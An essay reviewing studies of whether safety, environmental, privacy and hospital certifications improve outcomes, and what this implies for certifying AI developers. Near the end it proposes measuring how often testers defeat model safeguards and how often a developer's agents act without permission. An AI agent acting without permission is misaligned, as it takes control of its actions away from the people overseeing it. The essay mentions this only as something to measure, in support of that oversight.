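The most encouraging results come from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. It required certain procedures but no particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found that certified workplaces already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones before certification, and that certification was followed by a further reduction of about 20%.

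The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a company that sells such certificates. BSI says the research could "conclusively prove" that the standard makes workplaces safer, but a study without random assignment can't prove that conclusively. Still, the reduction in injuries was about the same across levels of severity. If managers had merely discouraged workers from reporting injuries, as some workers said happened in the government's Voluntary Protection Programs, I would expect a larger fall in minor injuries, which are easier to hide.

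Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profits improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. Certification may have caused these gains, but companies may also have applied when they were doing well and had money to spend on safety. The gains were larger in companies with more complex and tightly linked operations, where a fault in one place can quickly cause trouble in another. Among three certified companies in Iran, only one clearly improved, but three companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

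### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a scheme in which companies declared their own compliance instead of being certified by an outside assessor. The main American chemical trade association created it in 1989, after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

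King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much each facility would be expected to emit given its size and industry. They measured emissions rather than accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company.

Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than other companies of their size and industry. After the program began, they also improved more slowly relative to their industries, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. The industry cut its emissions by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have made the program look successful.

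The difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. There is therefore better evidence that the scheme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. King and Lenox also suggest that the scheme may have turned public attention to non-members and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would miss a real benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

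### Privacy seals on websites

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether websites with a privacy seal deserved more trust. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, entered a new email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the sites offered to check for spyware. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

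Among roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. In SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of these were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

The seal seems to have got worse over time. In January 1998, none of its 28 holders was a site that SiteAdvisor later judged untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 holders were. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that bad sites had always been bad. The trend therefore reflects which sites joined, not changes in members' conduct. It fits his explanation that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit until the public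 noticed.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site sent or ban bundling spyware with downloads. A site could make every change TRUSTe asked for and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The seal was supposed to be about privacy, but many visitors probably took it as a sign of general good conduct.

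A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. Because the sample was small, that rate wasn't significantly lower than the rate for sites with no seal, but the gap between the two seals is hard to attribute to chance. The stricter seal was much less popular. It had issued only 631 certificates, applicants faced delays, and the programme eventually closed to newcomers.

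### American hospitals

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that private bodies had accredited (a form of certification) with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. The study examined about 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for each hospital's size, region and other characteristics.

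| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical procedures | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and in patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's own standard. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion may be slightly too negative. The gap in medical deaths had a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and it missed significance because the researchers had set a stricter threshold to allow for testing four outcomes. A real gap of 0.4 points would matter, since it would mean four fewer deaths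 for every 1,000 patients.

But hospitals with more money could more easily afford accreditation, which should have made the accredited group look better. The state-inspected hospitals were mostly small and rural, and adjustment may not have removed all the differences between the groups. State inspectors also visited them every year, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and can't show how a hospital would do without any.

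Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, answered that 79% of 170 published analyses favoured accreditation and only 2% were negative. This count gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. Pellegrini also wants studies to focus on the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is partly fair, but an accreditor that checks whether nurses complete a form would then get credit for completed forms. Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier evidence concerned procedures that the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, emphasizes and assesses.

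Studies of patients' health are fewer and somewhat less favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 such studies, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. The results seem to depend on the study's method. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so better treatments at all hospitals could explain some of the fall. In Mexico, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a control group and found no significant overall improvement. Deaths in accredited hospitals may have risen, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

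### Certificates without the practice

Certified organizations also differ in how well they carry out a standard's requirements. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. On average, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance. Only the certified facilities that carried out the requirements well did better than uncertified ones.

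Some facilities may therefore benefit even when the average effect is zero. This doesn't help customers much, because facilities that follow the standard properly hold the same certificate as those that don't. Following the standard also may not have caused the better performance, since a well-run factory might follow any standard properly and pollute less anyway.

ISO 14001 certification can also attract plants with poor environmental records. Among more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, those that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to become certified, other things being equal. After certification, regulators fined certified plants just as often as similar plants without a certificate. The recently fined plants may have wanted to repair their reputations, and the certificate may have helped them do that without much improving their compliance.

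### Which features go with better results

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King more or less compared successful schemes with failures and concluded that the effective ones have a credible threat of punishment and clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. This is sensible, but the schemes come from different industries and differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which features made them effective. The studies test the effects of some of these features much better than others.

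| Feature | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Responsible Care set no emission targets and did not speed its members up, but OHSAS 18001 sets no injury target and injuries fell | Inferred, and the evidence conflicts |
| Outside verification | BBBOnLine checked more thoroughly than TRUSTe and had fewer bad sites | Partly tested, but the two seals may have attracted different applicants |
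| Loss of the certificate for failure | TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and Responsible Care had expelled nobody | Inferred |
| Assessors who don't depend on the applicant | Auditors in the Gujarat experiment became more honest | Tested in Gujarat only, together with other changes |
| Requirements carried out in practice | Only good implementers of ISO 14001 outperformed uncertified facilities | Tested as an association, not as a cause |

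The first row surprised me because nearly everybody recommends measuring outcomes. Lam and colleagues think accreditation may have done little for patients because it concentrates on procedures. They may be right, but OHSAS 18001 also concentrates on procedures. Perhaps procedures work when they affect the harm directly. Requiring somebody to check the guard on a machine prevents crushed fingers fairly directly, whereas many things besides hospital procedures affect whether an elderly patient survives pneumonia.

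The studies also don't show that an assessor paid by the applicant is useless. BBBOnLine charged applicants up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999, so who paid can't explain why one seal was so much better than the other. Together with the result from Gujarat, this suggests that payment by the applicant is one pressure among several, and that a certifier with strict rules and a reputation to protect can sometimes resist it.

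The best example of the threat of punishment is probably one that King and Lenox take from the political scientist Joseph Rees. American nuclear operators have an association that assesses their safety, and Rees considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The association twice gave its own assessment to the government regulator, which shut down a plant in one case. Cooperation was also easier because the operators were few and faced little competition. Frontier AI developers are few as well, but they compete fiercely.

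### New York City's audits of hiring software

Only one AI law, in New York City, is old enough for researchers to have studied compliance with it. Since July 2023, it has forbidden employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. It has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply.

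*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and co-authors, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than one in 20 employers had published an audit, but the rest had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that published no audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it, and an outsider can't tell which.

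The State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that officials also had trouble identifying companies that did not comply. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Neither investigation measured whether audited tools treat candidates more fairly, and this would be hard to measure with so few public audits. Employers who publish an audit are probably unusual, and some may have waited until the results looked good. A scheme for AI developers would avoid part of this problem if the government kept a public list of the companies it covered, because a missing certificate would then be informative.

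### Why AI developers are hard to study

Researchers have not yet established whether a good audit, certificate or safety rating predicts fewer incidents at an AI developer. Nobody can have tested this for periodic government safety certificates, because no frontier developer appears to hold one. A study of other ratings would need a reliable record of incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation has mandatory incident reporting and medicine has surveillance of side effects, while the United States has no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that system is new, and voluntary databases miss many incidents.

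Better records would not solve the main problem, which is that the worst harms are rare and there are few developers. Suppose an uncertified developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and certification halves that risk. Researchers follow three certified and three uncertified developers for ten years. The chance that none of the six causes a catastrophe is 0.98³⁰ × 0.99³⁰, or about 40%. Even if exactly one catastrophe occurs, at an uncertified developer, that outcome is only about a third more likely if certification halves the risk than if it has no effect.

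A standard formula gives the number of observations needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With rates of 2% and 1%, *n* is about 2,300 developer-years. Three developers would take more than 750 years to provide them.

A compulsory scheme would remove self-selection, because every developer above the threshold would have to take part, but it would also remove the comparison group. Smaller developers below the threshold would be a poor substitute, since their models are less capable. If assessors could not review everyone at once, officials could randomly choose which developers to review first and compare them with those still waiting. With six developers, the two groups could still differ considerably by chance, so researchers would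 also need records from before the first review.

### Nearer measures

Chemical accidents are rare, so King and Lenox studied emissions instead. AI researchers could similarly measure how often independent testers defeat the safeguards on a released model, how long a developer takes to fix a reported weakness, or how often its agents act without permission. If testers succeed in 10% of attempts against one model and 5% against another, the same formula requires only about 430 attempts on each, which a team could make in weeks. This would show that one model is harder to break, but not that certification is the reason, so researchers have to start measuring before the developer is certified.

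Papakonstantinou and colleagues would object that such tests still measure a model's outputs, not its effects on people. This is a good objection to a certificate that promises real benefits, but nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to measure its effects on people. Researchers should still be able to explain how what they measure leads to harm. For example, a filter that stops fewer requests for help with a biological weapon plausibly makes an attack more likely, whereas a shorter delay in publishing a safety report might have no effect on risk.

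Outside tests of released models also avoid the problem with incident reports, which can make a developer that monitors its models well look worse than one that doesn't.

Developers would prepare for any measure that affected their certificate, so researchers should keep the questions for at least one test secret and leave its results out of the certification decision.
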